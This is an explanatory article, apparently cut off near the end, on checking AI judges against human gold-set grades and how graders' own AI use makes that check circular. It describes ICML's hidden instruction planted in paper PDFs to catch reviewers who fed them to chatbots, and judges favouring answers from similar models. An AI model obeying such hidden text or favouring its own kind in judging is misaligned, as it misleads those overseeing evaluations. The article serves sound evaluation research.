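# When the human graders who check AI judges use AI themselves

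## How human grades are used to check an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls expert human graders the gold standard and lists the cost of their work among the main bottlenecks in evaluation. AI judges also make mistakes, so a developer needs to check one before relying on it, usually by having people grade a sample of the same outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. These people, who may be crowd workers, contractors or experts, are the graders, and the outputs they grade make up the gold set.

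Some graders use AI themselves. If a grader took a verdict from an AI, the judge's agreement with that verdict is partly AI agreeing with AI. Some people conclude that such grades are no longer an independent measure. Others reply that graders with good tools catch more errors, and that more accurate grades are a better standard for checking the judge.

### From a few hundred grades to many thousands

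Take a company whose chatbot answers customers' questions. An answer passes if it is correct and does what the customer asked, and otherwise it fails. The company wants to know the pass rate over tens of thousands of answers, and whether the next version of the chatbot will raise it.

The check starts with a sample of perhaps 200 answers for people to grade. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, a manual page for an annotation tool, gives 100 to 200 human labels as the standard size. Label Studio, which sells annotation software, reports that Netflix used the same number of expert-labelled examples for a judge of show synopses, and that the judge agreed with the experts over 85 percent of the time. The graders work from a rubric, the written rules for what counts as a pass. Google's *Build an expert judge* advises rewriting the rubric wherever experts disagree over a pass or a fail, before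 building the judge.

The developer next puts the rubric into the judge's prompt, the instructions the model receives with each answer. The developer runs the judge on the graded answers, reads the cases where judge and graders differ, edits the prompt and runs the judge again. Some developers also paste the graders' corrections into the prompt as worked examples, as in LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections*. A prompt tuned on 200 answers will fit those 200 better than new ones, so it is wise to hold some graded answers back. The checklist in SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator* splits the gold set into a training part of 10 to 20 percent and two larger parts, one for repeated testing during development and one for a single final test. The developer then uses the error rates from the final test to correct the judge's figures on answers that no human has graded.

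OpenAI tells developers in *Evaluation best practices* that they can scale up once the judge "consistently agrees with human annotations". The judge then scores thousands of answers, and people mostly stop reading them.

The company still needs people to grade a fresh batch of answers every so often, because both the judge and the chatbot can change. The firm that provides the model behind the judge may update or retire it without notice, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of the ways AI-run evaluation goes wrong. The chatbot may also start to give kinds of answers that the gold set never contained. If the judge agrees with the human graders less than it did before, something has changed, and the company starts the tuning over.

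The human grades are used to tune the judge, test it, correct its figures and detect drift, so any AI influence on the grades affects all four steps.

### Agreement, kappa and F1

Suppose the graders and the judge have both gone through the 200 answers, with this result:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Graders: fail | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

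Raw agreement is the share of answers on which both gave the same verdict: (150 + 26) / 200 = 0.88.

The judge and the graders agree on 88 percent of the answers, but they would often agree by chance because both pass most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The graders pass 80 percent of the answers and the judge passes 82 percent. If both gave verdicts at those rates without looking at the answers, they would both say "pass" on 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656 of them and both say "fail" on 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036, for a total of 0.692. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, which is (0.88 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

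F1 measures how well the judge finds one kind of answer, in this case the failures. The graders also failed 26 of the 36 answers that the judge failed, so the judge's precision is 26/36, or 0.72. The judge failed 26 of the 40 answers that the graders failed, so its recall is 26/40, or 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low: 2 × 0.72 × 0.65 / (0.72 + 0.65) = 0.68.

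An example in Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* shows why raw agreement is not enough. Out of 100 items, 95 pass. One rater finds the five failures, and another labels everything "pass" without looking. They agree on 95 percent of the items, but kappa is 0, since chance alone would also give 95 percent, and F1 for failures is 0 because the second rater found none. F1 for passes is 0.97, so the score depends on which verdict it is computed for. The chatbot's judge also looks weaker when good and bad answers are scored separately. It passes 94 percent of the good answers but catches only 65 percent of the bad ones, and the SkillsMP checklist calls for more than 90 percent on both before the final test.

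All of this measures label-level agreement, which is whether the judge and the graders give the same grade to the same answer. Developers often care more about ranking-level agreement, which is whether the judge's scores put several systems in the same order as the human grades do. The two can differ. For example, if a judge wrongly fails one in ten good answers from every version of the chatbot and makes no other mistakes, its pass rates will all be too low, but it will still rank the versions correctly. Dietz and colleagues cite earlier work on dialogue systems in which the rankings matched perfectly while agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. They want developers to report both kinds of agreement.

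### Why the grades have to come from somewhere else

None of these formulas depends on how the graders reached their verdicts. If every grader copied the judge, raw agreement, kappa and F1 would all be 1, however bad the judge was.

The formulas measure agreement, but treating agreement as evidence that the judge works requires a separate argument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that in measurement theory, one can support a new measure by showing that it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This is called convergent validity. If graders respond to the quality of an answer, and the judge keeps reaching the same verdicts as they do, the most likely explanation is that the judge responds to quality too. But if the graders have seen the judge's verdicts, they may simply have gone along with them, and the agreement figure doesn't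 show which explanation is right. This fault is called circularity, which means checking a measuring device against a standard that the device, or a closely related one, helped to produce.

Independence here means that the human grader's mistakes and the judge's mistakes should have separate causes. The grades and the judge's scores should still correlate strongly, because both should follow the quality of the answers. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the shop allows 30. The judge was not given the returns policy and passes the answer. A grader who looks up the policy fails it, and the disagreement shows the developer that the judge misses this kind of error. But if the grader sees "pass" on the screen, next to a note that the answer is polite and complete, she may not look up the policy. If she then passes the answer too, the shared mistake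 counts as agreement.

Even graders who don't use AI can make the same mistakes as the judge. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish reliability (whether a measurement would come out the same again) from validity (whether it is correct), and argue that agreement is evidence only of reliability. Several people can misread an instruction in the same way, and a judge and a grader who never saw each other's verdicts might both grade long, confident answers too generously. Shared errors like these are a reason for caution about any gold set, but they are a different problem from a grader copying the judge's verdict.

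### Three ways AI gets into a grade

A grade is assisted if the grader saw any AI output about the item's quality before giving the grade, whether openly or in secret. Otherwise, it is unassisted.

An AI judge can influence human grades most directly through the grading screen. Potato has an inline mode that shows the judge's verdict, confidence and reasoning beside the answer, with an "Accept" button that fills in the matching grade. Every grade the person saves then goes into the running kappa between judge and humans, so the software is measuring the judge's agreement with people who were shown its verdict. Potato's *Judge Calibration* mode avoids this problem ("Blindness is structural", in the manual's words) by keeping the AI labels in a separate store that the grading page never draws on.

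A blog post from the University of New Hampshire, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, compares these two designs and objects to the first because of anchoring, the tendency of a value seen first to influence later judgements. The post adds that the damage spreads when the corrections go back into the judge's prompt. A correction exists only where the grader disagreed with the judge. In the coat example, the grader accepted the wrong 60-day answer, so it never becomes a correction and the judge gets no example of that mistake.

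Graders may also be allowed to use an AI tool that doesn't show them the judge's score, and what the tool does matters a lot. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a research prototype in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for good output. The user can edit or delete the criteria, and only the user gives each output a thumbs up or down. Eight of the nine people who tried it were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. Their grades are unassisted in the strict sense, since no AI had told them whether a given output was good. But GPT-4 had some influence on what they looked for, and it also wrote the automatic checks that the system then tested against their grades. A chat assistant that a grader may ask "is this answer right?" helps much more directly with the grade itself, and its replies are close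 to a second judge's verdicts.

The last way AI gets into human grades is through graders who use it secretly, either against the rules or where there are none. This happens in the largest operations. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their work over it. The developer doesn't know which grades came from an AI, or from which AI. With inline display, the developer at least knows that the AI was the judge itself and could compare those grades with others. A contractor's chatbot might be the same model as the judge, a related model, or a quite different one that makes different errors. The more closely it is related to the judge, the more the copied grades will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

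### Two other kinds of circularity

Several related faults have similar names, and the catalogue by Dietz and colleagues helps distinguish them. They wrote it for research on search engines, where AI judges now decide which documents are relevant to a query, but most of its fourteen entries also apply to AI judges elsewhere. They call it the Rubber-Stamp Effect when graders go along with the AI's label.

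The term "LLM Narcissism" refers to a judge's preference for text from its own model or model family. If a company's chatbot and its judge both run on GPT-4, the judge may score the chatbot's answers above another model's even where people see no difference in quality. The human graders don't cause this bias, and their grades can be sound. The company can reduce the bias by using a judge from another model family, but some may remain because the models' training texts overlap.

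A developer may also have used the judge to build the system being graded. Suppose the chatbot writes five drafts of each answer, the judge picks the best, and the same judge later grades that answer. The grade will naturally be favorable, because the judge has already chosen that draft over the others. Dietz and colleagues call this LLM-Eval as a Ranker, and they demonstrate it by re-sorting search results with a judge and then scoring them with that judge. It is a special case of what they call Circularity, which is any leak of the evaluation signal into the system under test (a narrower meaning than the general definition above). Training the chatbot on the judge's scores would be another case.

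The first check for both of these faults is a comparison with human grades. If the judge overrates prose from its own model family, or drafts that it selected itself, unassisted graders will fail some answers that it passed. For this reason, Dietz and colleagues recommend human annotators as the guard against a leaked evaluation signal. The Rubber-Stamp Effect removes that safeguard. A company could easily have all three faults at once if its chatbot, judge and graders' tool all came from one model family, and its agreement figures would still look excellent.

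### What unassisted graders get wrong

Human grades can be wrong even when the graders don't use AI. Harvey and colleagues describe expert "gold labels" as a stand-in for a true value that may be unknown or contested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. That is a standard to aim for, and OpenAI lists disagreement among human experts as an ordinary difficulty of human evaluation. OpenAI also says that strong AI judges agree with human preferences over 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. An AI judge that disagrees with a human grader in a fifth of cases may therefore be doing no worse than a second human grader would.

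Some of the trouble comes from how developers collect the grades. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-written text, which found vague instructions and often undefined criteria. According to the University of New Hampshire post, people are poor at reducing a long response and a complex rubric to one number, and without support they overlook relevant details and interpret the rubric differently from one another.

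Graders also change their minds as they go. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners who build software on language models write checks for a program that pulls the names of well-known people and things out of tweets. The researchers found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, and they called the result criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began with the rule that every item the program extracted must be a proper noun, but wanted to relax it to "most" after seeing how often the outputs broke it. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent.

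Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle after enough grading, because their participants had adjusted the criteria to fit the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep coming. Nine people with up to 40 minutes each are weak evidence for this, and contractors who apply a fixed rubric for weeks may well drift less. But drift is still a problem for a gold set. If a grader fails answers without a link to the returns page on Monday and passes them by Thursday, the 200 grades contain two standards, and a judge tuned on them will match neither very well.

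The argument for AI help is that a tool could bring the grades closer to the truth by flagging the 60-day error or reminding the grader on Thursday of Monday's rule. If the tool is the judge itself, it would also bring the grades closer to the judge's own. Kappa would go up whether the grades moved toward the truth or toward the judge's grades.

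## How often graders use AI

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often people use AI to grade AI outputs. Journalists have interviewed graders who do it and obtained the rules they work under, but their articles include no rates. Researchers have estimated AI use among crowd workers who write summaries and scientists who review papers. Those percentages can't simply be applied to a gold set, because written text contains traces of AI use that a grade doesn't.

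### Contractors on OpenAI projects

The best evidence about paid graders is Cox's reporting for the news site 404 Media on OpenAI's contractors. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, each of which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Cox's earlier article *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes one such project, in which a contractor reads a real user's prompt to ChatGPT, summarizes what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses.

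The contractors may not use AI for their work, and neither may the reviewers who check it. For reviewers, the ban also covers the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers may not run a contractor's text through GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are "not reliable", according to their instructions. Instead, they have to judge the overall pattern of the work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-like punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast completion. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time.

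Two of the three contractors told Cox that people had been let go for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three had worked for Mercor, a firm that hires specialists to train and evaluate AI models. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

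This is good evidence that the rules exist, that some contractors break them, and that firms dismiss people for it, but much weaker evidence of how many contractors break them. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1 percent or 20 percent. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but people presumably post only what they already suspect.

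The contractors' ratings help to improve ChatGPT, and Cox doesn't report whether OpenAI also uses any of them to check an AI judge. But the task is much the same, and a developer who bought grades for a gold set from the same kind of firm would have the same reasons to worry.

### Workers who admit to it

In June 2026, New Scientist published an article by Matthew Sparkes about people who are paid to supply AI developers with conversations and tests but have chatbots do the work. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post about AI models that learn from AI text, quotes the article's opening, where Sparkes cites multiple whistleblowers and calls the practice "seemingly widespread". HuffPost Greece reports in more detail what three of the whistleblowers said, using the names Alice, Bob and Carol.

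Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against AI and was visibly trying to catch people using it, but she didn't think they could stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. In a passage of the article that a forum user, Infrapink, posted in English, she says that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. If she is right, the dismissals at OpenAI's contractors are poor evidence of how many people use AI competently.

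Bob used AI against the rules while working for Outlier, a training platform. Outlier then promoted him to a job catching others who did the same. A program called Hubstaff took screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob looked through them for evidence. He found ChatGPT open in other tabs and desktop folders whose names revealed that workers were using AI. He said management's attitude varied from light tolerance to an outright ban.

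Carol's account is perhaps the most useful for thinking about grades, because she started by using AI to check her work rather than do it. She was terrified of losing her income, so she had an AI look for mistakes against the project's guidelines. After that, it became easier to run everything through a language model. She now uses one model to help write scenarios and another to help make the accompanying files. A grader could easily go from asking "have I applied the rubric correctly?" to asking "what grade should this get?". Even asking the first question can make the grade AI-assisted, but a grader who does so might sincerely answer no when a survey asks whether they "use AI to do the task".

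These accounts come from people who chose to talk to a journalist, and they are mostly about producing conversations, tests and scenarios. They include one reassurance. Models can degrade badly when they train on AI text, but Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thinks the worst case is unlikely in practice, because even 10 percent human data is enough to prevent a collapse. His point is about training, so it doesn't show that a developer can reliably check a judge against a gold set in which nine in ten grades came from an AI.

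An older case does involve ratings. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes Josh Dzieza's *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), a report on the people who label data for AI companies. One of them, a Kenyan annotator, ran several accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria, and he said he got high marks for quality. He is only one person, but ratings made this way would make a gold set circular.

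### Estimates from written answers

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had run crowdsourcing studies with free-text answers, 44 said they had observed AI use in their data.

The 44 percent figure is the share of researchers who had noticed any AI use, not the share of workers who used AI. A researcher who found a single suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as one who threw away half of a dataset. Some of the evidence is also weaker than the word "observed" suggests. Of the 44 researchers, 28 named an AI-like writing style as a sign and 28 named unusually fast completion, while only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. Some of the suspected answers may have come from people who write blandly or work fast.

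The number could also be too low. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the other 56 researchers may have missed AI use or never looked for it. In support, they note that more experienced researchers were more likely to have observed it, including 60 percent of those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience. These researchers may be better at spotting AI use, but they have probably also run more studies and so had more chances to see a case.

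The researchers recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts and emails to people who had published on crowdsourcing, mostly in natural language processing. Those who consider AI use a problem were probably more willing to answer. Of the 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, but the survey asked about free-text answers, so it doesn't show how many of them had bought AI-made ratings without noticing. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that little is known about how and when crowd workers use language models in practice. Nine of their 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had told them not to.

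The usual estimate of how much of the work AI did comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). They hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise extracts from medical research papers, and received 46 summaries. They trained a classifier to detect signs of ChatGPT in the text, such as a lack of variety in word choice, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed their summaries or pasted them in. Neither method proves AI use, since people can write blandly, and a worker might draft a summary in another program and paste it. Using both, they estimated that AI had done between 33 and 46 percent of the work, as reported in Equity Mates' *The People Paid to Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work to AI*.

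That is 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries. The range reflects uncertainty about which summaries came from an AI, and chance adds more. If the true share among all workers on the platform were 40 percent, a random sample of 46 summaries would often give anything from 26 to 54 percent, even if the classifier never made a mistake. The task also suited a chatbot unusually well, because ChatGPT could already summarise a passage in seconds in 2023.

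Velutharambath and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. This figure is self-reported, so it misses people who hid their use, and it counts people who used AI rather than answers that came from it. Still, it suggests that the EPFL estimate was not peculiar to one small sample. Experiments by Veselovsky and others on preventing AI use have reduced it but not eliminated it.

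### Peer reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Scientific peer review is in some ways closer to grading than summarising is, because a reviewer judges a paper's quality against written criteria and explains the verdict. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) produced an unusually well-documented count of AI use by its reviewers, which its chairs describe in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues' *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

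ICML had two policies for reviewers that year. Policy A banned the use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish the review. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had said they preferred it or were happy with either.

To catch violations, the chairs hid an instruction for language models in the PDF of every submitted paper, where human readers wouldn't see it. A model that followed the instruction would include two particular phrases in its review. The chairs drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden instruction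 and mentioned it.

The chairs found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to work without AI. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own submissions at the conference, and ICML rejected those submissions, 497 papers in all. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that this could happen.

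The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, where some AI use was legitimate and the chairs took no action. The share of Policy A reviews is the more relevant rate, but the chairs don't say how many of those there were. The 795 violations would be about 2 percent of Policy A reviews if half of all reviews fell under that policy, and about 10 percent if only a tenth did.

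The count of 795 reviews is a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied the answer with little or no editing. In their tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time, so even this kind of use probably produced more reviews than they found. At a success rate of exactly 80 percent, 795 detections would imply about 990 such reviews. Reviewers could also avoid detection by rewriting the AI's text or if they knew about the hidden instruction, which was public for almost the entire review period.

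As far as the chairs could detect, only 51 of the 506 reviewers used AI in more than half of their reviews. The others either used it for only some papers or sometimes avoided detection. If graders behave similarly, a gold set will include work from many people who copied a few grades from AI, and those grades will remain after a developer removes the obvious cheats.

In 2026, a second machine learning conference, ICLR, required reviewers to disclose any use of language models, but disclosure gives a rate only among honest reviewers. ICML may eventually have more informative results, because it randomly assigned some reviewers to the two policies to compare the outcomes.

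### Why a grade leaves so little trace

All of these estimates rely on analysing text or on people admitting they used AI. A summary of a medical paper contains a hundred or more word choices, and a chatbot makes them in a recognisable way. But a grade of "pass" looks the same whether a specialist spent ten minutes on it or a chatbot supplied it.

Finding ICML's hidden phrases in a review is much stronger evidence of copying than a grade that matches the judge's. Suppose the graders at the company described earlier, who agreed with the judge on 88 percent of its chatbot's answers, worked without AI. A grader who copies the judge will always match it, and one who works alone will match it 88 percent of the time, so a matching grade multiplies the odds of copying by only 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14. For most models, the hidden phrases would appear in a copied review at least 80 percent of the time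 and in an honest one with a probability of at most 0.0001. Finding them therefore multiplies the odds of copying by at least 0.8 / 0.0001 = 8,000.

Copying is easier to detect when one person has graded many answers. Over 200 answers, an honest grader would match the judge on about 176, so someone who copied all 200 of the judge's verdicts would stand out. But someone who copied 60 and graded the other 140 honestly would match on about 183. That wouldn't look suspicious, because chance alone often shifts an honest grader's total by four or five, and some honest graders agree with the judge more often than others. The comparison also fails if the grader consulted a different chatbot, whose verdicts may differ from the judge's as often as an honest grader's would.

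Other kinds of evidence get weaker too. Keystroke records helped at EPFL because the workers had to enter a whole paragraph, but a grader who only clicks on an answer has no text to paste. Screenshots like those at Outlier can still show a chatbot on the same computer, though not one on the grader's phone. Speed is ambiguous because random or sabotaged grades can be as quick as copied ones. A fourth contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the model. Such grades also damage a gold set, but by lowering the judge's agreement with the graders.

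A written explanation beside the grade gives a reviewer something to inspect, as in Project Lily, where contractors write a summary and critiques as well as ratings. But a chatbot can produce the text without the rating, or the rating without the text. A contractor who isn't confident in English might choose a rating unaided and ask a chatbot to write the critique. Another might take the rating from a chatbot and write a few sentences of justification by hand. A reviewer who looks for AI style would flag the contractor who judged independently and miss the one who didn't. The ICML chairs give a similar caveat about their own count, which shows only that a peer reviewer used a language model at some point while writing the review.

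The true rate for grading could be lower or higher than the estimates for writing, depending on the task. Graders have little reason to use a chatbot to give a two-line answer a thumbs up or down, because pasting the answer in takes longer than reading it. But when they have to rate a long technical answer on seven criteria, a chatbot saves them a lot of effort at little risk. Developers also most need a person's own judgement on tasks like this, because an AI judge is more likely to get them wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect AI-assisted cheating in labelling tasks where nobody has the correct answers, but a detection method is not an estimate of how common the cheating is.

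### Expert graders

There appears to be no public estimate of how often expert graders use AI. This gap matters because developers pay more for experts to get a standard they can trust.

Some experts use AI even when they have agreed not to. At least 506 ICML reviewers broke a rule against AI that they had chosen or accepted, although they knew the subject and had professional reputations to protect. Both are reasons to expect experts to use AI less than crowd workers do. Expert work also often pays better, but the reviewers didn't have that incentive. Mercor describes its contractors as experts, so Cox's reporting probably covers some experts as well.

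Expert graders can also face heavy pressure. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist who did evaluation work for a leading AI lab through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her paid hours fell from twenty a week to three in total over her last two weeks. Her colleagues, many with advanced qualifications, worried that a single poorly rated task could end their contracts. Carol gave the same kind of pressure as her reason for starting to use AI, but the article doesn't mention AI use by the graders, and pressure doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

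The firms that hire experts could report more than any journalist about how often graders use AI. Mercor knows how many people it has removed for using AI, how many it employs, and which tasks the removed people had completed. A published removal rate would still be a minimum estimate of AI use, because it would leave out everyone whose AI use Mercor never confirmed.

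## What copied grades do to the statistics

Nobody knows how often graders copy from an AI, but we can calculate how much a given amount of copying would distort the figures. A simple model with made-up numbers can show the main effects.

Every answer in the model deserves either a pass or a fail. A grader who works without AI gives the right verdict on 85 percent of answers, and the judge gives it on 75 percent. Their errors are independent given the truth, which means that the grader is no more likely to slip on an answer the judge gets wrong than on any other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

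0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675

A developer with unassisted grades would therefore measure 67.5 percent agreement, which is lower than the judge's real accuracy because some of the graders' own mistakes count against the judge.

Now suppose that some of the grades come from an AI tool. The copying rate, c, is the share of answers on which the final grade is simply the tool's grade, and s is how often the tool agrees with the judge. If graders copy at random, without regard to the answer in front of them, then

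measured agreement = c × s + (1 − c) × 0.675

Experiments such as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) test how people respond to suggested labels, but the formula works for any value of c.

### When the tool is the judge itself

If graders copy the judge on 40 percent of the answers, c is 0.4 and s is 1. Measured agreement rises 13 points, from 0.675 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.675 = 0.805, even though the judge has not changed. The accuracy of the gold set falls four points, from 0.85 to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.81.

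An analyst might try to correct for the graders' mistakes. If the graders were independent and 85 percent accurate, a judge with accuracy j would agree with them on 0.15 + 0.70j of the answers. Setting this equal to 0.805 gives j = 0.94, although the judge is right only 75 percent of the time. An analyst who knew that the grades were only 81 percent accurate, but still thought them independent, would get an even worse estimate of 0.99, because the calculation would attribute more of the remaining disagreement to the graders' errors.

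| Copying rate | Accuracy of gold set | Agreement with judge | Inferred accuracy of judge | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 67.5% | 75% | 74.5% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 74.0% | 84% | 73.3% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 80.5% | 94% | 75.2% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 87.0% | over 100% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 93.5% | over 100% | 88.6% |

Once c exceeds 0.54, agreement passes 85 percent, which is more than even a perfect judge could achieve with independent graders who are right 85 percent of the time. An analyst with a trustworthy figure for the graders' accuracy could then see that something was wrong. At lower copying rates, even that analyst could miss the problem, because the result is wrong but plausible.

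### When the tool is a different model

Copying from an AI other than the judge doesn't always inflate agreement. In the formula, agreement rises only if s is above 0.675, which means the tool agrees with the judge more often than an unassisted grader does. Two models that are each right 75 percent of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of answers. With such a tool and c = 0.4, measured agreement would fall from 67.5 to 65.5 percent.

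The best case for assisted grading is an accurate tool whose errors are independent of the judge's. Such a tool raises agreement only if it is right more than 85 percent of the time, and the increase then reflects more accurate grades. With a tool that is 95 percent accurate and c = 0.4, the gold set becomes 89 percent accurate and agreement with the judge rises to 69.5 percent, the same as with independent graders who are 89 percent accurate.

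Whether copying inflates agreement depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same answers. For two models that are each 75 percent accurate, s = 0.625 + 0.375 × correlation, so copying inflates agreement if the correlation is above about 0.13.

Published estimates are mostly well above that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Unlike kappa, it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies, assuming their errors are independent. It can also use the probability each model gives to each option. For pass/fail verdicts from two equally accurate models, the measure without those probabilities equals the error correlation.

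Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also tested nine models as judges of 39 others and found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama model, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. These are correlations on questions with fixed answers, and the researchers don't claim to have shown what causes them.

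*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of more than 350 models, reached a similar conclusion. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. The rate was higher for models from the same company, but also for pairs of accurate models that had no company or architecture in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

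These percentages can't be used as values of s. When the only verdicts are pass and fail, two models that are both wrong about an answer always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority verdict of 100 human annotators was the standard. The average error correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

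The most recent figures suggest that using better models doesn't stop AI judges from making the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built on five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56.

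| Error correlation between tool and judge | s | Agreement at c = 0.4 | Inferred accuracy of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 62.5% | 65.5% | 72% |
| 0.21 (small open-weight models) | 70.4% | 68.7% | 77% |
| 0.56 (leading models) | 83.5% | 73.9% | 84% |
| 1 (same errors) | 100% | 80.5% | 94% |

The table applies these correlations to models that are right 75 percent of the time, which is questionable for the leading ones. But on a second set of response pairs, the same three models were only 71 percent accurate and their correlation was 0.60, which also gives an s of about 83.5 percent. A grader who secretly used one of these models to grade answers for a judge built on another would probably do about half as much damage as one who copied the judge itself.

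Choosing a judge made by a different company than the graders' favourite chatbot may not help much. Among six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, too low to inflate agreement in the statistical model used here, but few graders would choose the weaker tool.

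The baseline of 67.5 percent is also too low, because it assumes that unassisted graders and the judge make errors independently. Some answers are hard for everyone, so they will share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would agree on 70.6 percent of answers without any copying. A tool would then inflate the agreement rate only if it agreed with the judge more often than that.

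### Why agreement between graders gives little warning

Developers often have two people grade the same answers and treat high agreement as a sign of good grades. If both graders copy from the same tool, their agreement should rise, which might seem to reveal the copying.

Copying barely raises agreement between graders at moderate copying rates. In the model, two unassisted graders agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of answers. When each copies the judge on a random 40 percent of answers, both copy on 16 percent and always agree there. Only one copies on 48 percent, and they agree on 67.5 percent of those. Neither copies on 36 percent, and they agree on 74.5 percent of those. Overall, they agree on 75.2 percent of answers.

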